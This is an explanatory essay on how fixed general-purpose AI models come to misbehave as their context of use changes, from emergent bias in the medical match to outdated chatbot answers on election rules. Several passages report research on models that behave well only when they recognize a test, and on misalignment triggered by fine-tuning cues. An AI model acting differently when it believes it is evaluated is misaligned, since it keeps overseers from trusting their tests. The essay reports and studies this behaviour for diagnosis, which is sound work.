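# Misbehavior in general-purpose AI models that appears when their context of use changes

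## Emergent bias, the original account

A general-purpose model is an AI model, usually a large language model, built for many tasks rather than one stated use. Such a model can pass its tests and later begin to do harm without changing, because different people use it, people use it for different purposes, or society has changed. In 1996, before these models existed, *Bias in Computer Systems*, a paper by the design researcher Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, described this problem in ordinary software and called its unfair form emergent bias. One of the paper's main examples was the program that assigns new American doctors to their first hospital jobs.

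### Couples in the medical match

Since 1952 a central clearinghouse, now the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), has placed graduates of US medical schools in hospital residencies. Applicants rank the hospitals where they interviewed, hospitals rank the applicants, and an algorithm uses these rankings to match them. The economist Alvin Roth's *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms* (2007) traces the history of that algorithm and shows that the original version was equivalent to the following procedure. Each hospital makes offers to the applicants at the top of its list. Each applicant holds the best offer so far and rejects the rest. A hospital that receives a rejection makes an offer to the next applicant on its list. When no hospital has an offer left to make, the offers applicants are holding become final.

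The outcome is stable, meaning that no hospital and applicant who were not matched with each other would both prefer each other to the match they got. Stability matters because the clearinghouse is voluntary, and a pair who would both gain by going around it will eventually do so. There is some evidence that such schemes last because they are stable. Roth (2012), in *The Theory and Practice of Market Design*, compares clearinghouses in a range of professions, including several that regions of the British health service set up independently in the 1960s. The stable ones mostly survived and the unstable ones mostly collapsed, apart from two small British schemes that each served a single medical school and a single hospital.

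But the guarantee assumes that every applicant wants one job and can rank jobs one at a time. In the 1950s this was close to true, since nearly all medical students were men and hardly any had a spouse in the same graduating class. Women's share of US medical graduates then rose from 8% in 1967–68 to 21% ten years later and 49% by 2008–09, according to *Matching with Couples* (Kojima, Pathak and Roth, 2013). Two graduates married to each other want a pair of jobs, and the value of each job depends on where the other one is.

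The people who ran the match noticed this and added a rule for couples in the early 1970s. Partners still submitted separate lists, but they named the communities where they would both be willing to work and declared one of themselves the "leading member". The clearinghouse placed the leading member first, then processed the other partner's list in a way that favored a job in the same community. As Roth notes, the rule often placed couples in the same city, but they often turned the jobs down and made their own arrangements with hospitals.

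An example in Roth's Nobel lecture shows why. A couple gets two jobs in Boston, one good and one bad, when they would have been happier with two pretty good jobs in New York. Under the leading-member rule, the leading member ranks the good Boston job first and gets it. The clearinghouse then looks for a Boston job for the other partner and finds the bad one. Neither partner could specify that they wanted Boston only if both jobs were good, and otherwise New York. If the New York hospitals would also have preferred this couple to the people they were matched with, both sides have a reason to deal privately, and the match is unstable even though the algorithm ran without an error.

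Couples could rank pairs of jobs for the first time in the 1983 match. That removed the crudest fault but exposed a deeper one, because a stable match may not exist when some applicants want pairs. Roth and Elliott Peranson redesigned the algorithm to handle this, and the match has used their version since 1998. For some time it was unclear why the new algorithm worked so well. Kojima and colleagues explain mathematically that if couples are few relative to the size of the market, and applicants' lists are short, the probability that a stable match exists approaches 1 as the market grows. The redesign therefore also depends on an assumption about applicants, but a much safer one than the assumption of 1952. The newer assumption seems to be holding, as the program enrolled 1,258 couples in 2026 and placed them at a rate of 93.0%, according to NRMP's *2026 Match by the Number* (2026).

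The original algorithm had no defect that a test on the applicants of 1952 would have revealed. The usual short account, in which the algorithm stayed the same while society changed, is slightly oversimplified. The leading-member rule was a response to that change, and it failed because its designers assumed that couples wanted to be in the same city, when they wanted the best pair of jobs.

### Three sources of bias

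Friedman and Nissenbaum used "bias" in a narrow sense. A computer system is biased, on their definition, if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against certain people or groups in favor of others, where unfair means that it denies them a good, or assigns them a bad outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. Both halves of the definition do work. Suppose a credit-scoring program garbles one applicant's record through a random glitch, and the applicant happens to have an ethnic surname. That is an unjust result, but it isn't bias, because nothing systematic produced it. Conversely, the Patriot missile batteries of the 1991 Gulf War had a clock error that made them less accurate the longer they ran. The failure was systematic and people died of it, but it singled out no group unfairly, and so Friedman and Nissenbaum left it outside their account. (A good deal of what can go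 wrong with a general-purpose model resembles the Patriot more than the credit program, which is one reason the account needs some stretching to fit.)

They examined 17 computer systems from fields such as banking, medicine, education and law, mostly through published descriptions. They identified where the bias in each system came from, grouped these sources into general categories, and tried the categories out on further cases. This is a reasonable way to find out what kinds of bias exist, but it can't show how common each kind is, because the 17 systems weren't sampled from a larger population.

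Three categories came out of it:

- Preexisting bias comes from attitudes and institutions that were there before the system. A lender who writes a personal racial prejudice into the specification for loan-approval software is an example.
- Technical bias comes from the limits of tools, or from an algorithm that fails to treat everyone fairly under all the conditions that matter. Take a program that schedules take-offs and settles ties by the alphabetical order of the airlines' names. No one dislikes the airlines at the end of the alphabet, but their planes wait longer.
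- Emergent bias arises only in use, with real users, and typically some time after the design is complete, when knowledge, the user population or cultural values have shifted. The couples in the medical match belong here.

"Bias in Computer Systems" divides emergent bias into two kinds. In the first, society learns something that the system does not or cannot incorporate. The paper's example is an imagined medical expert system for AIDS patients that has no mechanism for adding new discoveries about treatment. In the second, the users differ from the people the designers had in mind. They may differ in expertise, as when a bank installs a cash machine with long written instructions in a neighborhood where most people cannot read. They may also differ in values, as when a mathematics game that rewards individual competition is given to pupils whose culture prizes cooperation.

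The cash machine would be biased on the day the bank switched it on, so "emergent" means that the bias arises from the interaction between a system and its users, usually but not always after a delay. The couples don't fit the subtypes perfectly, because they differed from single applicants in what they were asking for rather than in expertise or, as far as anyone knows, values.

### The British Nationality Act program

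A second case from the 1996 paper shows how several categories of bias can occur in one program. In the summer of 1983 a group of researchers translated much of Britain's new citizenship law into Prolog, a programming language whose statements are logical rules. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) explains how the program worked. The Act's opening clause becomes a rule of roughly this form: a person is a British citizen if born in the United Kingdom, after the Act came into force, to a parent who at that time was a citizen or was settled there. To answer a question about a particular person, the program reasons backwards from the conclusion to the conditions and prompts the user for any missing facts.

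Some of the potential for unfairness was preexisting bias, which came from the Act Parliament passed. The Act counted a man as the father of only his legitimate children but a woman as the mother of all of hers, and a faithful translation of the Act keeps that difference.

Prolog's logic caused another problem, because it treats whatever it fails to prove as false. The Act, however, presumes that a newborn found abandoned in Britain has a qualifying parent unless someone shows otherwise. A literal translation would fail to prove that either unknown parent qualifies, treat both as unqualified, and deny citizenship to the child the clause was meant to protect. Sergot and colleagues noticed this and rewrote the condition. Had they missed it, the program would have had an unintended technical bias against foundlings.

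Emergent bias could arise simply because the users changed or time passed. In the sample session that Sergot and colleagues print, the user must say whether a man named William had the right of abode on a given date in 1982 under the Immigration Act 1971 as then in force. An immigration lawyer can answer that, but an applicant or a clerk without legal training may well guess, and a wrong guess produces a confident wrong answer about someone's nationality. Bias could also come from new case law, since there was none when the group wrote the program, a few months after the British Nationality Act came into force. Courts would later interpret phrases such as "good character", which the program left undefined, but the program would still give its 1983 answer to someone whose position a later ruling had improved. People with lawyers would learn of the change while people who relied on the program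 would not, which makes the result a bias and not merely an error.

All of this harm was potential, since the program was an experiment that its makers never intended as a fully functional system, and they ran only a limited number of test cases through it. They also foresaw part of the problem. They wrote that they kept the rules close to the wording of the Act partly to make the program easier to maintain as legislation changed and case law grew, but this would help only if someone kept the program up to date.

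### What designers can do about it

Friedman and Nissenbaum made three suggestions for dealing with emergent bias. Designers should work out the probable contexts of use, not just the intended one, and design for them. Where they can't design for a context, they should state the limits within which people can properly use the system. If bias emerges anyway, they should act responsibly and correct it.

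They also conceded that no one can ask designers to anticipate future contexts without limit, and their own main case illustrates this. Someone might have raised the possibility of two-doctor couples with the founders of the match in 1952, but women were still only 8% of graduates fifteen years later, so it would have been hard to call such couples probable. Stating limits would have suited the nationality program better. A notice reading "for lawyers; law as of 1983; no case law" takes little effort to write and covers both of the emergent problems, provided that users read it and that anyone who passes the program on includes it.

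So a lot depends on the third suggestion. Friedman and Nissenbaum cited the medical match as a good example of it, because the people in charge responded to the couples' situation by changing the algorithm. I think that's fair, though the dates are sobering.

According to Roth, couples were already enough of a problem in the 1960s that the match tried to accommodate them. The leading-member rule followed in the early 1970s, the ranking of pairs in 1983 and the full redesign in 1998. Getting from the first attempts to the redesign took about three decades, even though the institution was conscientious, had only one algorithm to run once a year, and could easily see that couples were leaving the match.

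The 1996 paper became part of value-sensitive design, a wider program that Friedman and others were developing in the same years. This approach takes account of human values throughout the design process instead of checking for them at the end. Designers go back and forth among three kinds of work. In conceptual work, they identify whom a technology affects and which values are at stake. In empirical work, they study how people use the technology and what they care about. In technical work, they examine how particular features support or hinder those values. They also consider people who are affected by a system but never use it, such as the patients of a hospital that fills its posts through the match. The approach covers values such as freedom from bias, privacy, autonomy and informed consent.

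### How developers train, test and release a general-purpose model

Assumptions about users are harder to find in a large language model than in the match or the nationality program, because the model does not consist of rules that people wrote and can read, as the other two did.

Developers first pre-train a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network runs through an enormous body of text, repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure shifts the weights slightly to make the words that actually came next more probable. With enough repetition, the network gains a great deal of factual knowledge and a command of many languages and styles, in proportion to what the text contained. The model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which the training data contain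 little or nothing.

A pre-trained network continues whatever text it receives, which isn't enough to make it a useful assistant. Alignment training then teaches it to be helpful, honest and harmless. Typically, the developer first trains it on example conversations that show the desired conduct, then uses reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model produces answers, human raters or other models score them, often against written rules, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. A model that has gone through this process is called aligned, even if it still misbehaves, meaning that it acts in ways that violate its developer's rules or ordinary moral standards.

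Before release, developers test the model on fixed sets of questions, hire people to provoke it into breaking its rules, and set it simulated tasks to see whether it has dangerous abilities. Every test, like every training conversation, involves some guess about who will write to the model, in what language, for what purpose and for how long. Together, these guesses make up the assumed context, which is the context of use that developers take for granted in the design, data and tests, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

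After release, people the developer has never met use the model. Some use the developer's own chat product. Others use it through a deployer, a company or public body that builds the model into a product or service, adds its own standing instructions, and may connect it to documents or tools. With tools and a goal, the model can work as an agent, pursuing a task over many steps with little human input between them. Ordinary use does not change the weights. Replies vary because the model receives different text (the deployer's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents or saved notes) and because its word choice is partly random. A context change is a gap that appears or grows after release between the assumed context and the actual one, while the weights stay the same. Developers also replace their models with new versions, often within months, but a fault introduced by a new version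 is a separate problem.

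## How a fixed model comes to misbehave

A model whose weights never change can misbehave more often this year than last if the kinds of conversation in which it tends to misbehave become more common, even if no single conversation contains anything new.

### Shares and rates

Divide the model's traffic into segments. A segment is any part of the traffic that someone measures separately, such as one language, one task or one group of users. If segment *i* makes up a share *wᵢ* of all conversations, and the model misbehaves in a fraction *rᵢ* of them, the overall misbehavior rate is

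*R* = *w₁r₁* + *w₂r₂* + … + *wₙrₙ*

A hypothetical model misbehaves in 0.1% of coding chats and 2% of personal advice chats. At release, 95% of its chats are about coding and 5% are about personal advice, so the overall rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.195%. A year later, the mix is 70% coding and 30% advice, and the rate is 0.70 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 2% = 0.67%. A developer that had promised to keep the rate below 0.2% would have broken that promise without changing the model.

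Someone who asks this model for advice runs the same 2% risk as on the first day, but more people now ask for advice. The overall rate can also hide this risk. If coding grew until advice was only 1% of traffic, the overall rate would fall to 0.119%, while people asking for advice would still face a 2% risk.

The rates inside a segment can change too, when people bring new kinds of input to it. Suppose advice-seekers used to want help wording an awkward email, and now many of them discuss a failing marriage every night for weeks. If the rate for advice rises from 2% to 3% as a result, the overall rate at the new mix becomes 0.97%. Counting the change of mix first, it accounts for 0.475 points of the total rise and the new inputs for 0.3 points. (Counting the new inputs first gives them only 0.05 points, because advice was then a small share of traffic. Anyone who reports such a split should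 state the order.)

How much counts as "mix" also depends on how finely the traffic is divided. Suppose 90% of advice chats were short, with a 1% rate, and 10% were long, with an 11% rate, for the original 2% overall. If long chats double to 20% of the segment, its rate rises to 3%. That can look like the effect of a new kind of input if all advice chats are grouped together, but dividing them by length shows that it is a change of mix. With fine enough segments, nearly any change could be described this way, but the formula helps with prediction only if someone has measured the rates. If the tests left out a kind of conversation, its rate is unknown, and good scores on other kinds may be little help in estimating it.

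### What a test score leaves open

Suppose a developer trains ten models with the same code and data, changing only the random numbers that set the starting weights. All ten score about the same on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but was kept back for testing. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can return many such models. The models may have learned quite different things, but the developer can't tell them apart by this score, so chance partly determines which one the developer releases.

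In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues tested ten models that detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models differed only in the random starting values for the final stage of training. Accuracy varied more from model to model on a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the models had nearly identical calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies) on each of the four familiar camera types, but clearly different calibration on the new one.

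D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. They trained BERT, a model with 340 million weights, five times from scratch, then fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models got between 96.0% and 96.5% right. The researchers then measured how closely each model's association of professions with women tracked women's actual share of those jobs in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and a model's accuracy on the pronoun task barely predicted its correlation.

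A change in the population can also expose such differences. In a third experiment, 1,000 simple models predicted eye pressure from genes, using data from a mostly British group. They performed similarly on British test data but varied far more on people outside that group, and their performance on the two groups was only weakly related (a rank correlation of 0.135).

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar problem, in which the training data contain a misleading pattern. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that worry them, and a model trained on photographs of these lesions learns to treat ink as a sign of cancer. Any model that does well on those data will rely on the ink, so studying the data could in principle reveal the fault. An underspecified training process, however, can produce one model with a fault and another without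 it.

In either case, training had already determined how the retinal model would handle images from the fifth camera, and the model did not change when someone bought that camera. A fixed general-purpose model is in a similar position, but with far more kinds of untested input.

The evidence is old for this field and comes from small, narrow models. Today's training data are far more varied, and alignment training should rule out some of the bad candidates. But D'Amour and colleagues still found the effect in an image model that had first learned from a much larger dataset. Repeating the experiment on a leading general-purpose model would be extremely expensive because it would mean training the model several times.

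Another approach, which takes fewer resources, is to change the situation given to a single finished model. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) tests 12 language models for what it calls "brittle safety", in which a model sticks with a nominally safe action after the situation changes and makes that action harmful. The models were 17.4 percentage points more brittle on safety tasks than on commonsense tasks, and high accuracy on the unaltered situations did not guarantee that a model would avoid this failure. In many of the failures, the model had correctly predicted the consequences. These models had plausibly learned which actions are usually safe without reliably learning to act on the reason, which a test made of usual cases can't reveal.

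### One model, five writing tasks

General-purpose models also do many jobs with the same weights, and the job can influence their judgments. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the job to test this. They were responding to earlier researchers who had asked models to choose between pairs of options, found orderly preferences, and treated these as fixed properties of each model. Those researchers had checked that the results held under rewording and reordering, but had not given the models a different task.

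Trhlik and colleagues gave five models the same choices within four writing tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog (vlog) script. A fifth, "neutral" condition contained only the question. In the other four, a line at the top named the task, and a line after the options told the model to reason within that task before choosing. The models ranged from a small Llama to Claude Sonnet 4.6 and made over 1.2 million choices in total.

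In one experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had models compare 15 countries, seven from the Global North and eight from the Global South, on six traits. Four traits were subjective (better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people and a more interesting culture). The other two, democracy and life expectancy, have published measures. Each model compared every pair of countries on every trait, in both orders, 20 times per context. For each model and trait, the researchers then tested whether the choices differed between each pair of contexts.

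They found a statistically significant difference in 37% of those 300 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about 5%. To see how much ordinary prompt noise could explain, they reworded the questions for Llama 3.3 70B, for which the figure was also 37%. Rewording produced significant differences in 10% of comparisons, and changing the randomness of the model's word choice produced them in 5%. All five models leaned more toward the Global South than their average when writing a vlog, and more toward the Global North in the neutral condition. The gap between the two groups' average ranks moved by 1.9 places across contexts on subjective traits and by 0.4 on measurable ones.

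The other experiment covered 50 outcomes, including saving a life in a given region, receiving or owing money, saving 100 animals, an AI system gaining computing power, the model avoiding shutdown, and nuclear war. Trhlik and colleagues used the model's choices between outcomes to estimate a utility for each one. The larger the gap between two outcomes' utilities, the more consistently the model picks the outcome with the higher utility. The researchers set the utility of "no change" to zero in every context so that utilities could be compared across contexts.

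The broad ranking of outcomes barely changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. Nuclear war, for example, still ranked very low when the model was writing a vlog. But on average 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The implied exchange rates between outcomes also changed, and for the median pair the largest ratio of utilities across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from copying and modifying itself above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions considered. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog and for none in the other three contexts.

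The exchange rates deserve more caution than the country rankings. Noise alone would produce a gap between the largest and smallest of five estimates, and Trhlik and colleagues ran their rewording and randomness checks only on the countries. When they made the Qwen model answer without reasoning, its median shift fell from more than 2 times to 1.36 times. The country result held up better. The Llama model showed more significant differences without reasoning than with it, although the swing between North and South was smaller. All the prompts were in English, and the design can't distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user wants to read.

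### From forced choices to real use

None of this is misbehavior yet. A model that prefers Peru's vibes to France's in a vlog and reverses itself in an essay has harmed nobody. One reason to discount such reversals is that the model had to pick something. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing abstract values. Every model did so in at least 48% of cases, and some did every time. Many of the preferences that forced choices produce may therefore be nearly random, and a change of context can easily reverse them. But a deployed model can't always abstain. If an employer asks it to shortlist five applicants, it will have to make close calls.

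It is also unclear how much a model's preferences affect the quality of its work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found which outcomes seven models ranked high and low. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund one of those outcomes if the work won a competition. Judges that couldn't see the promise preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The judges could detect effort, since they preferred the work 76.8% of the time when the prompt simply urged the model to do well. Offering to fund something plainly harmful made the work worse.

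Other evidence, however, shows that models' preferences can be reflected in their conduct, at least in which task they pick and how long they persist. In an experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), models had to send money with a tool that always returned an error, and they tended to keep trying longer for recipients they said they liked more. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models had to carry out whichever task they chose, and they showed similar preferences over questions and occupational tasks.

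Free writing seems less sensitive to context. When Trhlik and colleagues had nine models write on 100 topics in the same five contexts, the models' rankings on emotion and personality scores changed with the context, but the differences were tiny, with a median of 0.3 percentage points. Together, these results suggest that context matters most for close judgments, such as ranking applicants or allocating scarce help, and less for tasks like drafting routine letters.

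### How well emergent bias fits

Friedman and Nissenbaum wrote about programs with a specific job, such as matching doctors to hospitals. A general-purpose model is meant for almost anything, so it arguably has no intended context to depart from.

Developers can't train or test a general-purpose model on everything it might be used for, and the example conversations, raters and tests they choose give it an assumed context. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* gives a small example. Its neutral condition, a bare question with no apparent context, produced some of the most distinctive results, though earlier researchers had used it as a baseline. The models reasoned in a formal, hedged style in this condition, closer to a school essay than to a Reddit post.

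The context assumed for a general-purpose model can also differ between stages of its development. For example, pre-training may have included a great deal of Swahili, while the alignment conversations contained little of it and the safety tests none. A Swahili speaker would then be relying on abilities the model learned in pre-training, in a language where its conduct was barely trained and never tested. This makes departures from the assumed context harder to identify than in the match, where the essential assumption was that applicants want one job each. Saying that a context has changed is therefore of little use without naming what was missing, such as a language, a length of conversation or a tool.

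A stronger objection comes from Friedman and Nissenbaum's own 1996 definition, which counts a system as biased only if it is unfair to a group. Like the Patriot missile's failure, much misbehavior by general-purpose models is harmful without being unfair in this way. A model that gives dangerous advice in 2% of long personal conversations, no matter who is having them, does harm but isn't biased under that definition.

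This objection is correct, so we should keep two terms. "Emergent bias" should refer only to cases where the burden falls unfairly on a group. The wider class is misbehavior caused by context change, and it has the same mechanism, in which a system meets conditions that its designers didn't allow for. Which term fits a case has to be settled empirically, because segments often coincide with groups. If most of the people who have those long conversations can't afford a therapist, the 2% begins to look like bias. To find out, we need to know who is in the segment as well as its rate.

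Machine-learning researchers already speak of distribution shift, in which the data a model meets in use follow a different probability distribution from its training data. For measurement, this vocabulary is better than the term from 1996. It covers both the change of mix and the new inputs, and researchers can draw on decades of statistics. It also covers a change in the right answer to an old question, usually called concept drift. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, list drift among the causes of biased data, but they also stress that bias only has meaning relative to some goal or reference, which a probability distribution can't supply. The 1996 term is still useful because knowing that the inputs have changed doesn't tell anyone who is worse off, whether that is unfair, or who should have foreseen it.

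A model can also help cause the change in its own context of use, which the term "distribution shift" makes easy to overlook. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (Dobbe, Dean and colleagues, 2018) describes emergent bias as feedback between a system and the world it acts on. Its clearest example is predictive policing. Police patrol where the software predicts crime, they make more arrests where they patrol, and the arrest records go back into the software. Surveillance of a neighborhood can therefore keep growing whatever its true crime rate. A model with fixed weights doesn't learn from its own effects as this software does, but its users can still learn from it and change what they ask, so part of the feedback loop remains.

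### Portability, deployment and redesign

Later researchers developed the 1996 idea in ways that suit general-purpose models better. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst and colleagues described the portability trap, in which a tool designed for one social setting may mislead or do harm in another. They blamed it partly on programmers learning to value code that they can reuse anywhere. A general-purpose model is an extreme case of such reuse because it is designed to work in many settings. Advice not to move a tool between settings is therefore of little use to the model's developer, though it still makes sense for a hospital or a court deciding whether to adopt the model.

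In a framework for sources of harm in machine learning, first circulated the same year, Harini Suresh and John Guttag used the term "deployment bias" for a mismatch between the problem a model is meant to solve and the way people use it. One of their examples is a tool that was built to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending but that courts use to help decide the length of a sentence. This use is wrong even if the inputs are what the designers expected and the predictions are as accurate as before. Neither testing the model alone nor comparing old and new inputs would reveal the problem.

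These accounts mostly explain how a mismatch arises, while Ibo van de Poel and Steven Umbrello were more concerned with what designers should do about it. Van de Poel argued in 2020 that the values people intend for an AI system can differ from those its design embodies, and both can differ from those it realizes in use. In 2021 he and Umbrello proposed extending value-sensitive design over a system's whole life, so that designers monitor for unintended effects on values and redesign the system when they find them. One of their reasons was that AI systems can adapt after release and lose the values their designers put in. A model with fixed weights doesn't adapt in that way, but its surroundings change, so the proposal applies to it just as well.

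### Telling context change from other causes

A rise in complaints can have several causes. The developer may have updated the model, a deployer may have fine-tuned it (trained it further on its own data), attackers may have found a way around its rules, or the model may behave well only when it recognizes a test. To narrow down the cause, the developer can run release-day inputs through today's system and today's inputs through the release-day system. This requires having kept a sample of the old inputs and the release-day system, including its standing instructions and filters. Graders must judge all the outputs by the same standard, or a change in grading will look like a change in the model.

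| Cause | Old inputs, today's system | Today's inputs, release-day system | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context change | Same as at release | Misbehaves as it does now | The inputs are ordinary use that the original tests left out |
| Model update | Often different | Behaves better | The version record shows a change |
| Fine-tuning | Can look unchanged | Behaves better | Use prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data |
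| Attack | Same as at release | Misbehaves as it does now | Removing the manipulative text stops the misbehavior |
| Concealment | Same as at release | Misbehaves as it does now | Adding signs of a test, and nothing else, reduces the misbehavior |

If the outputs haven't changed but people now judge them differently, the replays will look alike under any one standard. Regrading the old outputs by today's standard then shows that the facts or norms have changed, which is also a change in context.

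The warning about fine-tuning comes from *Conditional misalignment* (2026), which included tests of models fine-tuned on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. These models showed almost no misbehavior on a standard set of questions. But when the same questions were wrapped in classroom-style text like that in the training data, one of the models, a version of GPT-4.1, misbehaved at a significant rate on some of them. A deployer that noticed such misbehavior and reran only the standard questions would have wrongly ruled out the fine-tuning as the cause and blamed its users.

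Concealment is the hardest to distinguish from context change, because both produce good behavior in tests and bad behavior in use. A useful comparison keeps the task the same and varies only whether the prompt frames it as an evaluation, as live use or as neither. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a pilot of this method on a handful of models. OLMo-3 was the only family in which the evaluation framing made the aligned model refuse more than the live framing did, and the version without the later alignment training showed the opposite pattern. Even a clear difference of this kind shows only that the framing affects behavior, and isn't evidence that the model means to deceive anyone.

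## Facts and norms that change after training

In the simplest context change, the same users ask the same questions as last year and the model gives the same answers, which are now wrong.

### How a correct answer expires

The Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to basic questions about the 2024 European elections* (2024) reports that GPT-4o answered 705 when asked in Italian and German how many members of the European Parliament voters were about to elect. The outgoing parliament had 705 members, but the new one would have 720.

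The European Parliament had had 705 seats since Britain left the EU in 2020, so several years of text repeated the number and pre-training made it a very probable answer. Then the EU enlarged the parliament for the next election. The model hadn't changed, so it kept producing 705 with the same probability as before. Its confidence reflected how consistently its training text had given the number, and text about a long-standing rule stays consistent until the rule ends. In both cases GPT-4o apparently hadn't searched the web. It gave the right number in French and Spanish.

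A model can also miss changes that came well before its knowledge cutoff. Nevada has allowed same-day voter registration since 2019, but in a test in early 2024, PBS reported, four of five chatbots wrongly claimed that registration would close weeks before Election Day. This can happen when older pages outnumber newer ones in the training data. In *Dated Data* (2024), Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues found that a model's information on a subject is often current to a different date than its stated cutoff, partly because recent collections of web pages contain a lot of old material.

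It is hard to call it misbehavior when a model is unaware of a change that happened after its training. But a model can learn from its training data that election rules change often and that its own information stops at some date. If it still presents the previous election's deadline as certain, it falls short of the honesty that alignment training is supposed to teach.

### Seven chatbots on how to vote

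The best-known recent test of this took place before the US midterm elections of November 2026. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes the test, which the consultancy Dewey Digital ran for Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. The researchers took questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The questions covered every candidate in 63 close races and several topics, including voting rules. By late October, the researchers had analyzed 151,872 answers.

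In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about voting logistics contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, skip a required step or turn up on the wrong day. Gardner reports wrong or outdated facts in a third of Claude's answers, a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reported the companies' replies. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

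A fault like this barely changes an overall misbehavior rate. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.51% of US conversations in its consumer app concerned elections or voting. Even if a third of those had contained an error, only 0.17% of US conversations would have been affected. The company expected the share of election conversations to rise toward Election Day, when voters have the least time to discover a mistake.

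The October test is only partial evidence about knowledge cutoffs, though, because its 13.9% figure combines outdated answers with every other kind of factual error. For example, a deadline left over from 2024 counts the same as an invented one.

An earlier test did separate outdated answers from other errors. In June 2026, for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, asked six models 15 ordinary voter questions about each of ten states, in English and Spanish, with web search switched on. They compared the answers with a key compiled from official sources. In English, 6% of answers were outdated, 6% were inaccurate in some other way, and 16% were correct but left out something a voter might need. So about half of the plainly wrong answers were outdated. That proportion may not apply to the October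 test, since the institute chose its states partly because their rules had recently changed. It also asked each model each question only once per language.

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) seems to contradict both tests. The nonprofit found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's AI answers in autumn 2025, but none in January and February 2026. Part of the reason for Google's improvement is that in early February it began replacing its written election summaries with bare lists of links, which make no claims that could be wrong. ChatGPT's score looks like real progress, but many of the questions had stable answers, such as how to register or when the general election is. When the researchers asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out declared candidates 88.9% of the time. States United coded those lists as incomplete, not inaccurate, but a list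 that lags behind candidate filings is also out of date. Most of the gaps were in Arizona, where candidates were still filing.

The error rates of 0% and 14% can therefore both be right. Questions about stable rules and questions about recently changed ones belong in separate segments, and a test made up mostly of questions about stable rules is a poor measure of how often a model gets recently changed rules wrong.

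### Three election laws

Some of the errors that de la Fuente and colleagues found go back to particular legal changes. In Arizona, a voter whose mail-ballot signature officials can't verify has a few days to confirm it. The older law allowed five business days after an election for federal office, but a temporary law for the 2024–2026 election cycles allows five calendar days. Every model except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the old deadline. For the election of November 3, 2026, the real deadline fell on Sunday, November 8, and the old rule would have put it on Tuesday, November 10. A voter who trusted the chatbot and went on Monday would have been too late. (If the temporary law lapses on schedule, the old answer will become correct again, and a model that has learned the current rule will be the one that misleads people.)

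In Pennsylvania, a court ruled in 2025 that a missing or wrong date on the outer envelope can't by itself disqualify a mail ballot. All six models got this wrong in at least one of the two languages. Since 2024, Minnesota has let any adult US citizen witness an absentee ballot, but models' answers often required a notary or a registered Minnesota voter.

Two of these three changes were about two years old when the researchers ran the test, and the models could look things up, so a knowledge cutoff is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

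### What web search can and can't fix

In retrieval, a system fetches documents when a question arrives and adds their text to the model's input. This gives the model newer information without changing its weights. It is the standard remedy for knowledge cutoffs, and it often works.

A search can correct an old fact only if the model decides to search, and the model makes that decision with the same weights that hold the old fact. If 705 seems certain, the model has no obvious reason to check. In the June test, only a third of the answers without citations were accurate and complete, compared with roughly 63% of all answers. De la Fuente and colleagues think the missing citations probably mean that the model hadn't searched.

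The information a model finds also depends on the user's question. Utah requires mail voters to write four digits of an identification number on the ballot envelope, but in 2026 officials could still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When they asked broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 of 36 answers mentioned the digits, and 4 of those 9 explained that officials could check the signature instead. This limits the remedy's usefulness, because people who don't know about a rule, or don't know that it has changed, are unlikely to ask about it by name.

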